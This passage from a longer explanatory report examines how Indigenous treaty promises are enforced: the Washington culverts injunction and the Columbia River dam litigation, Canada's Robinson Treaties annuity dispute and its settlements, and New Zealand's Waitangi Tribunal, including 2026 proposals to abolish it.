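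The injunction also divided daily management between the tribes and the state. A tribe could regulate its own members' fishing if it had trained enforcement staff, access to fishery scientists and an approved membership roll. It had to discuss its rules with the state, allow monitoring and report its catch. The state had to forecast the size of each run and share its data. State and tribal officials now negotiate salmon seasons each spring, in a process called North of Falcon. If they cannot agree, either side can go back to court, so neither gains much by refusing to negotiate.

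### The culverts case

A right to half the harvest yields few fish if few return, so the tribes also asked the court to protect salmon habitat. In 1980 a district judge ruled that the state must not damage habitat so badly that the tribes could no longer make a moderate living. The appeals court set that ruling aside in 1985 because it was too abstract, and left the question for a dispute with specific facts.

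Twenty-one tribes brought such a dispute in 2001. They asked the court to make the state repair badly designed culverts, the pipes that carry streams under its highways, because these stopped salmon from swimming upstream. In 2013 Judge Ricardo Martinez ordered the state to fix or replace about 1,000 culverts that blocked 1,600 miles of habitat, as HeraldNet's *Tribes* (2025) reports. The most important repairs were due by 2030.

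The appeals court upheld the order, reasoning that the tribes would have understood Stevens's promise to mean that there would be fish to catch. In 2018 the Supreme Court split four to four, with Justice Anthony Kennedy not voting because he had taken part in an earlier stage of the litigation. The tie left the order in force but set no national precedent.

The state had corrected 146 of the culverts by June 2024, according to the *Statewide Culvert Remediation Plan Update* from the Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT, 2024). A year later it had corrected 176, which WSDOT (2025) said had reopened about 55% of the blocked habitat, up from 50%. At five percentage points a year, the state would reach the 90% target in about 2032, two years late. But WSDOT planned to speed up and expected to have 155 to 175 more barriers under construction contracts in the current two-year budget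 period.

The cost has risen sharply. By 2019 the state had allocated $1.4 billion and needed $2.4 billion more, according to WSDOT's *Fish passage*. By early 2025 it had committed almost $4 billion, and WSDOT's *Fish Passage Cost Management Report* (2024) estimated that it needed another $5 billion, partly for newly discovered barriers and failing culverts.

The benefit to salmon is less certain. Martinez's order does not cover culverts owned by counties, cities or private landowners. HeraldNet cites a Seattle Times analysis that found an average of nine other barriers upstream and two downstream for each one the state had fixed. The Tulalip Tribes reply that the state is removing the most expensive barriers, which makes local projects worthwhile. WSDOT's *Federal court injunction for fish passage* reports that state surveyors have also found fish spawning upstream of more than half of the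 recent projects. This is encouraging, but it does not measure how many additional salmon the repairs have produced.

### The Columbia River agreement

Several tribes in the Columbia River basin have similar treaties from 1855, but Boldt's case does not cover the basin. A separate federal case, *United States v. Oregon*, governs their share of the catch. Federal dams are the main threat to the fish. The basin once had at least 16 stocks of salmon and steelhead. Four are now extinct and seven are endangered or threatened, according to WTOP News' *Judge orders changes to Columbia and Snake river dam operations* (2026).

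Conservation groups and the state of Oregon have fought the government over the dams for decades. In December 2023 the Biden administration reached an agreement with Oregon, Washington, conservation groups, and the Yakama, Umatilla, Nez Perce and Warm Springs tribes. The government promised $1 billion over ten years for salmon recovery and support for tribal clean energy projects. In return, the plaintiffs asked the court to pause the lawsuit.

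In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw, in a directive titled "Stopping Radical Environmentalism to Generate Power for the Columbia River Basin" (Missoula Current, *States, tribes get partial victory in Columbia basin salmon battle*). The other parties resumed the lawsuit, and Judge Michael Simon lifted the pause in September. Oregon and the conservation groups asked for an immediate order changing how the dams operated. Washington, the Nez Perce and the Yakama supported them as friends of the court (FOX 13 Seattle, *OR, WA and tribes head back to court*).

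Simon granted much of the request in February 2026. He required the dams to release more water through their floodgates, which lets young salmon avoid the turbines, and kept reservoirs at their 2025 levels although the government wanted them higher. The temporary order did not restore the $1 billion, but it largely restored the dam operations of the cancelled agreement, according to KLCC's *Judge orders protective measures for Columbia River salmon* (2026).

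Simon called the salmon a resource "protected by treaties", but his order rested on the Endangered Species Act. He found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in challenging a 2020 federal assessment that the dams were unlikely to jeopardize the fish. How the Act is applied can change with policy. OPB's *Washington tribes sue to save endangered species habitats nationwide* (2026) reports that the Swinomish and Squaxin Island tribes sued in July 2026 over the administration's reinterpretation of the Act.

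The 2023 agreement was broader than the Stevens treaties and provided more money, but a new president could end it without anyone else's consent. A president cannot cancel the treaties' fishing clause alone. Congress could override the clause by statute, as it did the Sioux treaty, but in the early 1960s it rejected three attempts to end the fishing rights. When the 2023 agreement collapsed, the plaintiffs were protected mainly because they had paused their lawsuit instead of dropping it.

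### What courts will and will not enforce

An Oklahoma court convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man, of crimes on land that the United States had promised by treaty to the Creek Nation in the 1830s. He argued that the land was still a reservation, where the state had no power to prosecute him. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four because Congress, though it had broken many promises to the Creeks, had never passed a law clearly abolishing their reservation. The decision changed who could prosecute crimes there but returned no land to Creek ownership.

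The Navajo Nation lost by the same margin in *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023). Its treaty of 1868 set aside a reservation in the dry Southwest, and the Supreme Court accepted that this included a right to water. The Navajo wanted the federal government to assess how much water they needed and plan how to supply it. The majority held that the treaty did not require this. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who had written the *McGirt* decision, objected that the Navajo were asking the government only to identify the water rights it already held for them.

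The culverts case falls between these two. Washington had built the culverts that blocked the salmon, so Martinez could order the state to stop interfering with a treaty right. The Navajo wanted the government to help them use one. The distinction is reasonable, but ending the interference could cost Washington almost $9 billion, and the justices who heard the case split evenly on whether the treaties required the state to do so.

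## The Robinson Treaties: a clause for raising payments that was ignored for almost 150 years

In 1850 the Anishinaabe, a group of related Indigenous peoples, ceded a vast territory north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior to the Crown in the Robinson-Huron and Robinson-Superior Treaties. They kept reserves to live on and the right to hunt and fish, and the Crown promised them an annuity, a yearly payment with no end date. Both treaties included a clause that the annuity would rise if the land proved profitable, whereas American judges had to add an adjustment clause to the fishing treaties in Washington State. The Crown raised the annuity once, in 1875, to $4 a person, and was still paying $4 in 2025.

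### How the clause worked

The annuities began at £600 a year under the Huron treaty and £500 under the Superior treaty, or about $1.70 and $1.60 a person in Canadian money. Under what lawyers call the Augmentation Clause, the Crown had to increase the annuities "from time to time" if the ceded land produced enough for it to do so "without incurring loss". But the payment to each person could not exceed £1 a year, then worth about $4, or "such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order". The leading decision on the clause is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024).

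The parties spent years in court over that limit. The trial judge, Justice Patricia Hennessy, held that it applied only to money distributed to individuals. On her reading, the total annuity had no cap and had to reflect a fair share of the Crown's net revenue from the land. The communities would keep any amount above what their members could receive individually. The Supreme Court disagreed and called $4 a "soft cap". The Crown must raise the annuity to $4 a person when revenue permits. It must also decide whether to pay more than $4 and, if so, how much.

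Suppose 10,000 people belong to one of the treaties, and the Crown clears $1 million from the land in a year. If a fair share were a quarter, they would get $250,000 under Hennessy's reading. Individuals could receive at most $40,000 of that, and their communities would keep the rest. Under the Supreme Court's reading, the Crown must pay $40,000 and consider paying more, but the clause has no formula for the extra amount.

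The Crown also controlled the timing of any review, because the treaties set no date for one and gave no outside body the power to order it. After 1867 Ontario collected the revenue from the land while the federal government paid the annuities. In 1897 the Privy Council in London ruled on a dispute between the two governments over the cost of the increased annuities, in a case to which the Anishinaabe were not a party.

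The Anishinaabe had expected the Crown to respond if they complained. Justice Mahmud Jamal, who wrote the Supreme Court's unanimous judgment, recalled an assurance that they only had to "tug on the rope" and all would be restored (quoted in ABlawg, 2024). He added that they had been tugging for some 150 years and the Crown had ignored them.

At 2% inflation, a fixed payment keeps 1/1.02¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, of its value after 150 years, so $4 would buy what about 20 cents bought at the start. Actual inflation was probably higher. The Prince Albert Daily Herald's *LLRIB says it will pursue ‘all legal action and political avenues necessary’* (2026) equates $5 in 1914 with $139.50 in 2026, which implies about 3% a year.

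Inflation accounts for only a small part of what the Anishinaabe lost. If the annuity had kept up with 2% inflation, it would now be only about $78 a person. The clause tied the annuity to the revenue of a territory where companies later mined copper, zinc, nickel and gold, and a share of that revenue could have been worth far more.

### Section 35 and the duty to carry out the promise

The Anishinaabe of Lake Superior sued in 2001 and those of Lake Huron in 2014. Both cases came after the Constitution Act, 1982, whose section 35 recognizes and affirms existing Aboriginal and treaty rights. Before 1982 Parliament could override a treaty right by ordinary statute, as Congress did in the Black Hills. Now a government that infringes a treaty right must justify doing so in court. Removing section 35 would take a constitutional amendment, which normally requires the consent of Parliament and of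 at least seven of the ten provinces that together have at least half the population.

Although treaty rights were now in the constitution, the annuity stayed at $4 for more than 40 years after section 35 took effect, because the Crown could avoid raising it without repealing the Augmentation Clause. Section 35 helped the Anishinaabe only once they were in court, where Ontario's time limits on lawsuits did not bar their claims because those claims had constitutional status.

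The honour of the Crown then determined how much the Crown had to do. The Supreme Court of Canada explained that this principle governs how the Crown fulfils obligations it already has, and that nobody can sue over it by itself. Under the resulting duty of diligent implementation, the Crown must interpret a treaty promise broadly, in light of its purpose, and work to achieve that purpose. The Crown had not even considered an increase since 1875, so it had breached the duty and therefore the treaties.

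The Anishinaabe had also asked the judges to recognize a fiduciary duty, which would have required the Crown to put their interests first when it applied the clause. The Supreme Court refused because the Crown had never undertaken to manage the ceded land for them and had to weigh the wider public's interests when deciding on an increase. This was a real loss for the plaintiffs, because the Court held that the Crown did not have to account for the land's proceeds the way a trustee normally does.

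### Why the Court did not set a sum

The judges could have awarded damages. Hennessy had already heard months of evidence from economists about the Crown's revenue since 1850, though the Supreme Court had suspended that stage of the trial before she gave a decision. In July 2024 the Court instead gave the Crown six months to negotiate compensation with the Superior nations for the period since 1875. If the talks failed, the Crown would have to set an amount itself and explain how it had done so.

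The Court's main reason was that the Crown had never promised a particular sum above $4 in the treaties. It had promised to consider an increase and exercise its discretion honourably, and a judge who calculated the award would be exercising that discretion in the Crown's place. The justices also thought ministers were better placed than judges to weigh the needs of the Anishinaabe against those of other people in Ontario and Canada. They hoped an agreement would do more than a damages award to repair the relationship.

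The Court let the Crown propose the size of its own debt, even though Jamal wrote in the judgment that the Crown had been an unreliable and untrustworthy treaty partner for well over a century and had "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'". As a safeguard, the Superior nations could seek judicial review of both the talks and the amount. A judge who found either dishonourable could send the decision back or set the sum herself.

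The Court did limit the Crown's discretion over payment for the past. The Crown could decide how much to pay, but it could not look at its accounts and decide to pay nothing, because after such a long and serious breach that would be "patently dishonourable".

### The two settlements

The Huron nations avoided this process by settling in June 2023, five months before the Supreme Court heard the appeal. Canada and Ontario agreed to pay them $10 billion for past breaches, with each government paying half. According to SooToday's *Supreme Court allows part of Ontario's appeal in treaty annuities case*, the nations' litigation fund later said its leaders had been wise to settle while the outcome was uncertain. They probably were, because they settled while the Ontario Court of Appeal's more favourable reading was in force. That reading obliged the Crown to go beyond $4 whenever revenue allowed,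 whereas the Supreme Court made those further increases discretionary.

Fasken reported in 2024 that the Superior nations had not settled and were claiming $126 billion. The talks the Court ordered ran from August 2024 to January 2025. In December Canada and Ontario each offered $1.5 billion, and in January the nations asked for $35.696 billion. After two days of mediation also failed, the Crown set the amount at $3.6 billion, plus $40 million for legal costs. The nations challenged the process and the amount before Hennessy. Her February 2026 decision, the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), puts their population at 16,259, which gives the following amounts per person.

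| | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Superior nations' claim before the talks | $126 billion | $7.7 million |
| Superior nations' counteroffer, January 2025 | $35.7 billion | $2.2 million |
| Governments' joint offer, December 2024 | $3.0 billion | $185,000 |
| Amount the Crown set, January 2025 | $3.6 billion | $221,000 |
| Huron settlement, 2023 | $10 billion | about $228,000 |

Much of the gap came from the words "without incurring loss", because the parties disagreed about how much the Crown had earned from the territory. CP24's *Judge affirms $3.6B treaty settlement for First Nations in northwestern Ont* (2026) reports that the nations estimated resource revenue at $56.9 billion and added about $20 billion in taxes. Ontario's figure was $2.7 billion before interest. Canada started from $11.152 billion and assigned the nations 27%, or about $3 billion, the same as the joint offer.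 It then added $300 million to its half because of the severity of the breach and the nations' needs.

Hennessy preferred Canada's method because it deducted reasonable expenses. The plaintiffs had not done so, and Ontario had overestimated the expenses. Her reasoning on this point is convincing, since it is hard to tell without counting costs whether an increase would cause a loss.

The last two rows of the table are harder to explain. From the first meetings, the nations asked whether the governments meant to match the Huron settlement per person. For months the governments replied that they had taken no position, but both governments then used the comparison to justify their decisions. The nations argued that equal sums per person did not account for their greater poverty. They calculated that they would need $6.06 billion to narrow their income gap as much as the Huron settlement had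 narrowed the Huron nations' gap.

Hennessy wrote that if parity had not been a ceiling from the start, the match between the amounts would be an "implausible coincidence". She wrote that the governments' refusal to discuss it "brings no honour to the Crown". She also criticized them for sending negotiators without authority to agree to anything. Several chiefs felt this had reduced the meetings to a chance to "blow off steam".

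She upheld the $3.6 billion anyway. She found no bad faith, thought the nations' proposals had often been unwieldy, and accepted that the Crown could consider how its treatment of one treaty partner would affect another. Under the Supreme Court's directions, she had to ask whether the Crown had justified a sum within "a range of honourable results", not what sum she would have chosen. That standard gave the Crown a good deal of room, since a judge could uphold its figure even after finding that it had negotiated badly and had probably aimed at a fixed outcome.

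### Did the clause fail?

The Crown's long neglect suggests that an adjustment clause does little without someone to enforce it. The clause's wording also mattered. In 1875, without a court order, the Crown raised the annuity to $4, the limit of the compulsory increase. It then did nothing about the discretionary part for almost 150 years. One clause is weak evidence for a general rule, and even the compulsory increase took 25 years. But a duty to pay a stated sum is easier to check than a duty to consider paying more, and officials may find it harder to forget.

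For much of this period, the Anishinaabe could not easily have found anyone to enforce the clause. From 1927 to 1951, the Indian Act made it an offence to raise money for an Indigenous legal claim without the government's permission. When they did sue, the process was slow and expensive. The Superior nations waited 24 years for payment. The Huron nations' lawyers charged 5% of the settlement, or $510 million, which was more than the individual shares of 15 of the 21 Huron nations. A judge later cut the fee to $23 million, comparing the original arrangement to a lottery ticket (Castanet's *Judge says $510M in fees for lawyers in treaty case was unreasonable*).

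In the clause's favor, it gave judges something to enforce when they were finally willing to do so. Together the two groups of nations received $13.6 billion. Many other First Nations have treaties with fixed annuities and no such clause. One of them, the Lac La Ronge Indian Band in Saskatchewan, receives $5 a person under Treaty 6 and asked Canada to make up for lost purchasing power. Canada refused in March 2026, and a federal spokesman quoted in the Prince Albert Daily Herald explained that Treaty 6 "does not set out increases to annuity payments".

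The comparison would be more convincing if the other cases were over. The band's chief, Tammy Cook-Searson, says that Canada has settled annuity claims with nations under Treaty 8. Several Treaty 1 nations were in court in February 2026 seeking $11 billion. In July the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation sued over its own $5 annuity under Treaty 8, asking for a modernized payment but not arrears (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity*). If these nations win, Canadian courts will have found a duty to protect the value of a fixed payment, and the Augmentation Clause will look less important.

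The evidence so far suggests that the clause was worth having, but mainly for the people alive when the courts enforced it. It did nothing for the earlier generations who received $4 a year. It also did not deter officials from neglecting it, since they had little reason to expect that anyone would ever enforce it. Like the Sioux, the Anishinaabe won money rather than land, although in their case the Crown had promised money.

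The future annuity is still unsettled. The Supreme Court declared that the Crown must keep considering increases, at intervals consistent with its honour, but did not specify the intervals. In September 2025, Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) advised the minister, if asked why Canada was still paying $4, to say that Canada was working with Ontario and the First Nations to establish a process for updating the annuities. Some of Canada's modern treaties include scheduled reviews, and unless the new process does too, the Anishinaabe may have to sue again to get the next increase.

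## The Waitangi Tribunal: how it works and why it may be abolished

When the Crown neglected its promise to the Anishinaabe, they could complain only to the courts. Since 1975, Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, have also been able to go to the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission of inquiry into breaches of the treaty that the Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. By September 2026 they had registered more than 2,500 claims, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand Nationalist Party vows to scrap longtime indigenous tribunal*. Although the Tribunal can usually only recommend a remedy, two of the three governing parties campaigned in 2026 to close it.

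### One treaty in two languages

In February 1840 William Hobson, a naval captain acting for the British government, presented a treaty to northern chiefs at Waitangi. The missionary Henry Williams and his son had translated Hobson's English draft into Māori overnight. Agents then carried copies around the country, and more than 500 chiefs signed, almost all of them on the Māori version.

In the first article of the English text, the chiefs ceded "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". In the Māori text they gave the Queen *kāwanatanga*, a word missionaries had formed from "governor". The second article in English guaranteed Māori the possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. In Māori it guaranteed *tino rangatiratanga*, roughly full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and treasures. A chief who knew only the Māori text could reasonably have thought he was letting a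 governor control the settlers while he kept his own authority.

Better words for sovereignty were available. In 1835, some of the same northern chiefs had signed a declaration of independence that used *mana* for sovereign power. Historians still argue over whether Williams avoided the word to get the signatures or did his best with only one night to translate.

In 2014 the Tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed the treaty in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. Chris Finlayson, then Attorney-General, replied that the Crown undoubtedly had sovereignty and that the report did not change this. The two positions are compatible, because the Tribunal was describing what the chiefs had agreed to and Finlayson was describing who governs now. If both are right, the Crown did not get its present authority over those chiefs' territory from the treaty.

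### From 2,000 settlers to a large majority

About 2,000 settlers lived among roughly 80,000 Māori in 1840. The two populations were roughly equal by about 1858, when officials counted some 59,000 settlers and 56,000 Māori. By 1874 there were about 300,000 settlers and fewer than 50,000 Māori, so the settlers' share of the population had risen from about 2% to more than 85% in 34 years. Most of this change came from immigration, but introduced diseases also reduced the number of Māori. Māori now make up about 17.5% of the population, and The Straits Times' *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand’s political landscape* reports that their share should reach 20% by 2038.

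In 1840 the settlers relied on Māori for much of their food, and the Crown could not have governed most of the country by force. In 1863 the Crown invaded the Waikato region with thousands of British troops, and it later confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land. This was one of the faster reversals of power among the cases considered here.

The courts did not restrain the Crown. In 1877 a judge called the treaty "a simple nullity". In 1941 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, held that judges could not enforce the treaty unless Parliament had written it into a statute, and that is still the basic rule. A treaty with the Sioux, by contrast, was part of American law until Congress overrode it.

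### How the Tribunal hears a claim

Parliament created the Tribunal through the Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975, after years of Māori protest over land. At first the Tribunal could examine only Crown actions from 1975 onward. In 1985 Parliament allowed it to examine Crown actions back to 1840, including the confiscations and land purchases of the nineteenth century. A later amendment set 1 September 2008 as the last day for new historical claims, meaning claims about events before 21 September 1992. Māori can still bring claims about more recent events.

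Any Māori person can make a claim, alone or for a group, and nobody else can. The claimant has to show that something the Crown did, failed to do or proposes to do is inconsistent with the principles of the Treaty, and that it has caused prejudice, meaning harm to Māori, or is likely to. Suppose a ministry plans to sell a forest without talking to the tribe whose ancestors owned it. The claim fails if the tribe would lose nothing from the sale, even if it shows that the ministry should have consulted it.

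The Act refers to "principles" because the two texts differ and the Tribunal has to give weight to both. Parliament has never listed these principles. The Tribunal and the courts have worked them out case by case, and they now include partnership, active protection of Māori interests, and redress for past wrongs. The principles let the Tribunal apply a short document from 1840 to broadcasting or health policy. But because Parliament did not define them, critics have grounds to say that unelected people have decided much of what the Treaty now means.

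A panel of three or more members hears each claim, usually with a Māori Land Court judge presiding. The Tribunal can commission research, demand documents and summon witnesses. In 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the Tribunal's summons to a serving minister. Members are appointed for limited terms on the recommendation of the Minister for Māori Development, so the government has some influence over who hears claims against it.

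Historical inquiries cover whole districts and can take a decade. Kaupapa inquiries each deal with a national issue, such as fresh water. The Tribunal can also hold an urgent inquiry if the claimants face significant and irreversible harm and have no other reasonable remedy.

The Tribunal cannot examine a bill once a minister has introduced it to Parliament, unless Parliament refers the bill to it. This protects Parliament's freedom to legislate, but it also lets ministers choose when an inquiry ends. In February 2024 the government introduced a bill to abolish the Māori Health Authority two days before an urgent hearing on the plan, so the hearing could not go ahead.

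### The power to return land

The rule that the Tribunal only recommends has one important exception. In the 1980s the government began moving large areas of Crown land into state-owned companies, and Māori feared that the companies would sell the land before the claims to it were settled. In 1987 the New Zealand Māori Council won a case in the Court of Appeal because the State-Owned Enterprises Act forbade the Crown to act inconsistently with Treaty principles.

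The Crown and the Council then agreed on a safeguard, which Parliament enacted in 1988. Officials put a notice on the title of each piece of transferred land, and it stays there even if a private buyer acquires the land. If the Tribunal upholds a claim to the land, it can order the Crown to take the land back and give it to Māori. The Crown has to compensate the owner. The order becomes binding after 90 days unless the two sides reach their own agreement first. A similar rule covers Crown forest land.

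The Tribunal first used the power in 1998, over land in the town of Tūrangi, and the parties settled before the order became final. The power probably has most of its effect by encouraging settlements like this, since the Crown has more reason to negotiate when it might otherwise lose the land. In the example with sides A and B, the possible loss of land corresponds to a penalty for refusing to pay. The power does not apply to land that was already privately owned in the 1980s, or to broken promises about anything other than land.

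The Wairarapa Moana case showed that Parliament can also remove the Tribunal's power to order the return of land in the middle of a claim. In 1896 Māori in the southern North Island gave up two lakes in return for money and a promise of reserves nearby. Two decades later the Crown instead gave them land at Pouākani, hundreds of kilometres to the north, and afterwards took part of it for a hydroelectric dam. The dam now belongs to Mercury, a power company just over half owned by the state. An incorporation representing descendants of the lakes' owners asked the Tribunal to order the return of the land.

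In 2020 the Tribunal indicated that it was inclined to have the land returned to the incorporation. The High Court overturned this, partly because it thought returning land to people from another region would conflict with *tikanga*, or Māori customary law. In late 2022 the Supreme Court largely sided with the incorporation. At almost the same time, Parliament passed a settlement act for the wider tribe that ended the incorporation's claim.

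The government acted partly for the wider tribe. A trust representing the tribe had negotiated the settlement, and its members had voted for it, so the dispute was partly among Māori, over whether to take the agreed package or hold out for the dam land. But the Crown was the defendant, and its own legislature ended the claim just as the Crown was losing in court. By contrast, Congress revived a claim against the government when it changed the rules for the Black Hills case in the 1970s.

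### What governments have done with its reports

In 1983 the Tribunal reported on a planned outfall at Motunui, where a new fuel plant would have discharged waste near the shellfish reefs of the Te Ātiawa people. The government at first refused to change the plan but dropped the outfall after the claimants won public support. In 1986 the Tribunal found that the Crown had failed to protect the Māori language. The next year Parliament made Māori an official language and set up a commission to promote it. The Tribunal's historical reports have also given tribes an agreed account of their losses to take into settlement negotiations.

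In 2004 the Tribunal urged the government to abandon a proposed law that would vest the foreshore and seabed in the Crown before Māori could test their claims in court, but Parliament passed it. A claim about native plants and traditional knowledge was filed in 1991. The Tribunal took until 2011 to report on it, and the government began an organized response only at the end of that decade.

In 2019 the Tribunal recommended that the Crown explore with the claimants the idea of a Māori health authority. A Labour government opened the Māori Health Authority in 2022, and the next government closed it in 2024.

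Even in the successful cases, the Tribunal's influence is hard to measure. The Labour government of the 1980s, for example, already sympathized with the language movement and might have legislated without a report. The record is consistent with a modest role, in which the Tribunal gives a detailed case for acting to governments that are willing and some bad publicity to those that aren't. The minister must report to Parliament each year on the Crown's progress on the recommendations, but there is no penalty for making none.

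### The Treaty Principles Bill

In November 2024 David Seymour, leader of the libertarian ACT Party, introduced a bill that would have defined the Treaty principles in statute. Its principles were that the government had full power to govern and that everyone was equal before the law. Māori would have kept distinct Treaty rights only where a settlement provided for them. The bill would have taken effect only if voters approved it in a referendum.

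The Tribunal had already advised the government to drop the idea. The Otago Daily Times' *Seymour trumpets Act's 'excellent progress'* recounts that the bill led to the largest protest march in Wellington in decades and a record number of public submissions. On 10 April 2025 Parliament rejected it by 112 votes to 11, with only ACT in favour. The protest probably mattered more than the Tribunal's advice. ACT's partners, the centre-right National Party and the nationalist New Zealand First, had in any case promised to support the bill only as far as its first vote. Seymour accepts that the bill failed "in a technical sense" but argues that it reopened the question of what the Treaty means.

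### A claim from filing to response

National's 2023 coalition agreement with New Zealand First included a separate plan to review references to the Treaty in existing statutes. These references matter because of the 1941 ruling. Officials whom an Act requires to "give effect to" Treaty principles have to find some way of carrying them out, while those who only have to "take into account" the principles can consider them and then decide that something else is more important.

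On 23 February 2026 Cabinet agreed, without consulting Māori, to repeal some of the clauses and weaken others so that none would impose a duty stronger than "take into account". A Tribunal panel learned of the decision in mid-April, when the Crown's lawyers disclosed the part about education law just before a hearing on another education dispute.

On 21 April, claimants from the northern tribe Ngāti Hine filed a claim (Wai 3565) about the other statutes and applied for an urgent hearing. The Crown opposed the application, but the Tribunal's head, Chief Judge Caren Fox, granted it on 6 May. Fifty-six interested parties joined. A panel of three heard the case in Wellington on 2 and 3 June, and the Waitangi Tribunal (2026) published its report on 31 July, 101 days after the filing.

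The education panel had reported first, on 14 May. Its presiding officer called the plan "a major breach" in the letter to six ministers that opens the Waitangi Tribunal's *Hūtia te Rito o te Harakeke, kei Hea te Kōmako e Kō?* (2026). She thought it was as bad as the Treaty Principles Bill, and possibly worse, because Parliament had never been likely to enact that bill. The panel also said that officials had repeatedly warned ministers that too little was known about the plan's likely effects.

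The Ngāti Hine panel reached similar conclusions. It found that Cabinet had relied on a flawed rationale without supporting evidence, had not informed itself about the effects on Māori, and had put coalition commitments ahead of informed decisions. It expected poorer environmental and health outcomes for Māori if Parliament passed the changes. It recommended that the Crown pause the reforms, design any changes with Māori, and not repeal or weaken any Treaty clause.

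Reports differ on whether the plan covered 18 Acts or 19. The Ngāti Hine inquiry dealt with 18, including the Local Government Act and the Climate Change Response Act. Cabinet's decision also covered a 19th, the Education and Training Act, which Te Ao Māori News says the Tribunal had considered separately.

The government rejected the report at once. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon, who leads National, had not yet read it in detail but wanted "consistency and certainty" in the clauses. Paul Goldsmith, the minister in charge, said that voters had elected the government to make such changes and that the Tribunal tended to say everything the government did was wrong.

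On 15 September Goldsmith introduced three bills, which Te Ao Māori News describes:

- The Repeals bill removes references to Treaty principles from several Acts.
- The Standardisation bill gives descriptive references to the Treaty a common wording and leaves their legal effect alone.
- The Strength of Legislative Obligations bill replaces the various duties with "take into account".

Goldsmith denies that the bills weaken Treaty obligations and says they make the law more consistent, but the Tribunal's reading is much more convincing on this point. Consistency is a reasonable aim, since different Acts use different phrases for what may be similar duties. Cabinet could have set a consistent duty at any level, however, and it chose a maximum near the bottom of the range. An Act that now requires officials to give effect to the principles will require less of them under the bills.

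The recommendation that no clause should be repealed or weakened is easier to criticize. The panel had good evidence, much of it from the government's own officials, that the process was poor. The recommendation goes further by ruling out weakening any of the clauses in 18 Acts, whatever a better process might show.

The claim neither changed the policy nor delayed it. Goldsmith had told tribal leaders in May that the government had run out of time to pass the changes before the November election. Once he introduced the bills, the Tribunal could no longer inquire into them. The Tribunal has reserved the right to return to the subject if Parliament enacts the bills. Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves, so the new House would have to vote to revive these three, which Labour has promised to drop.

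### The case for closing the Tribunal, and the replies

National and New Zealand First also agreed in 2023 to refocus the Tribunal on the original intent of its founding law. A group of outside experts reviewed the Tribunal in 2025. *Waitangi Tribunal Review Still Behind Closed Doors as Election Looms* (Tukaki, 2026) reported that ministers were still considering the results in August 2026. The experts apparently did not recommend ending the inquiries into national issues, and the Minister for Māori Development, Tama Potaka, has said he would not support ending them, according to *ACT policy promises to end Waitangi Tribunal’s contemporary powers* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026). Nobody outside government can check what the experts recommended until ministers publish the report.

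ACT announced a more drastic plan in September 2026. It would limit the Tribunal to historical claims lodged by the 2008 deadline and close it automatically when the last of them is complete. Seymour credits the Tribunal for its historical work, which he considers nearly finished. He objects to its reports on current policy because he thinks elected governments should make those decisions. People who believe the Crown has acted unlawfully could still go to court. ACT would also add property rights for everyone to the Bill of Rights.

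New Zealand First would move faster. Its leader, Winston Peters, who is of Māori descent, promised a bill within 100 days of taking office that would abolish the Tribunal. A Treaty of Waitangi Completion Commission would finish the claims made before 2008, and a strengthened Ministry of Māori Development would handle newer ones. Peters thinks the Tribunal once had a justifiable purpose but now hears "imaginary grievances". He accused it in a speech of acting as "an authority above Parliament" (*National, Labour launch campaigns as NZ First targets Waitangi Tribunal*, Te Ao Māori News, 2026).

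That last charge is wrong. The government rejected the July report within days and introduced its bills six weeks later, and Parliament ended the Wairarapa Moana claim by statute. Seymour's complaint that the Tribunal sees itself as an alternative government is slightly more justified, because some of its recommendations go far into policy, but a government that disagrees can ignore them.

The appeal to original intent is also weak. Parliament set up the Tribunal in 1975 to hear current complaints and added historical claims ten years later. Both parties would let it finish the historical claims but end its original function of hearing current complaints.

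Hona Black, an academic and Māori language expert, points out in Te Ao Māori News' *Hona Black* (2026) that the Ministry of Māori Development is part of the Crown and answers to a minister, so under Peters's plan the Crown would rule on its own alleged breaches. This seems right. A ministry can help settle small problems early, but it is unlikely to report that its own Cabinet has broken the Treaty.

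ACT's plan avoids this difficulty by relying on the courts, which are independent. But New Zealand judges can enforce the Treaty directly only where a statute refers to it, and ACT supports the review that would weaken or repeal many of those references. According to Te Ao Māori News (2026), the party also wants to stop judges from using "broad Treaty interpretations" to find duties that Parliament did not enact. A Māori group with a new complaint could no longer go to the Tribunal and, in many areas, would have a weaker case in court.

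Seymour can answer that he intends this, because he thinks Māori should have the same legal protections as everyone else and no separate forum. That position is coherent if the Treaty mainly made Māori equal subjects of the Crown, as its third article suggests. But it is hard to reconcile with the second article, in either language, in which the Crown made specific promises to Māori about their property and authority. If those promises still bind the Crown, it is not odd that only the people who received them can complain of a breach.

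Te Pāti Māori, a party that campaigns for Māori self-determination, wants to strengthen the Tribunal by making its recommendations binding on the Crown, with deadlines and enforcement by the courts. It also proposes a new commission that could suspend government decisions that seriously breached the Treaty. Ministers would have to go to the High Court to proceed. The Greens support binding recommendations, but Labour does not, and its leader, Chris Hipkins, has ruled out letting a commission overrule Cabinet.

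### The election of 2026

New Zealand has one legislative chamber and no constitution that overrides ordinary statutes, so the Tribunal's survival depends on the balance in Parliament. On election night, 7 November, the three governing parties appeared to have a majority of two. The final count on 27 November reduced them to 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. The seat counts below come from Outlook India's *One Seat Short Of Power*.

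| Party | Seats | Position on the Tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| National | 40 | Has not published or acted on the government's review |
| Labour | 36 | Against making its recommendations binding |
| Greens | 17 | Make its recommendations binding |
| ACT | 13 | End its work on current policy, then close it after the historical claims |
| New Zealand First | 12 | Introduce a bill to abolish it within 100 days |
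| Opportunity | 7 | Campaigned on upholding the Treaty, without a firm demand about the Tribunal |
| Te Pāti Māori | 5 | Make its recommendations binding and enforceable |

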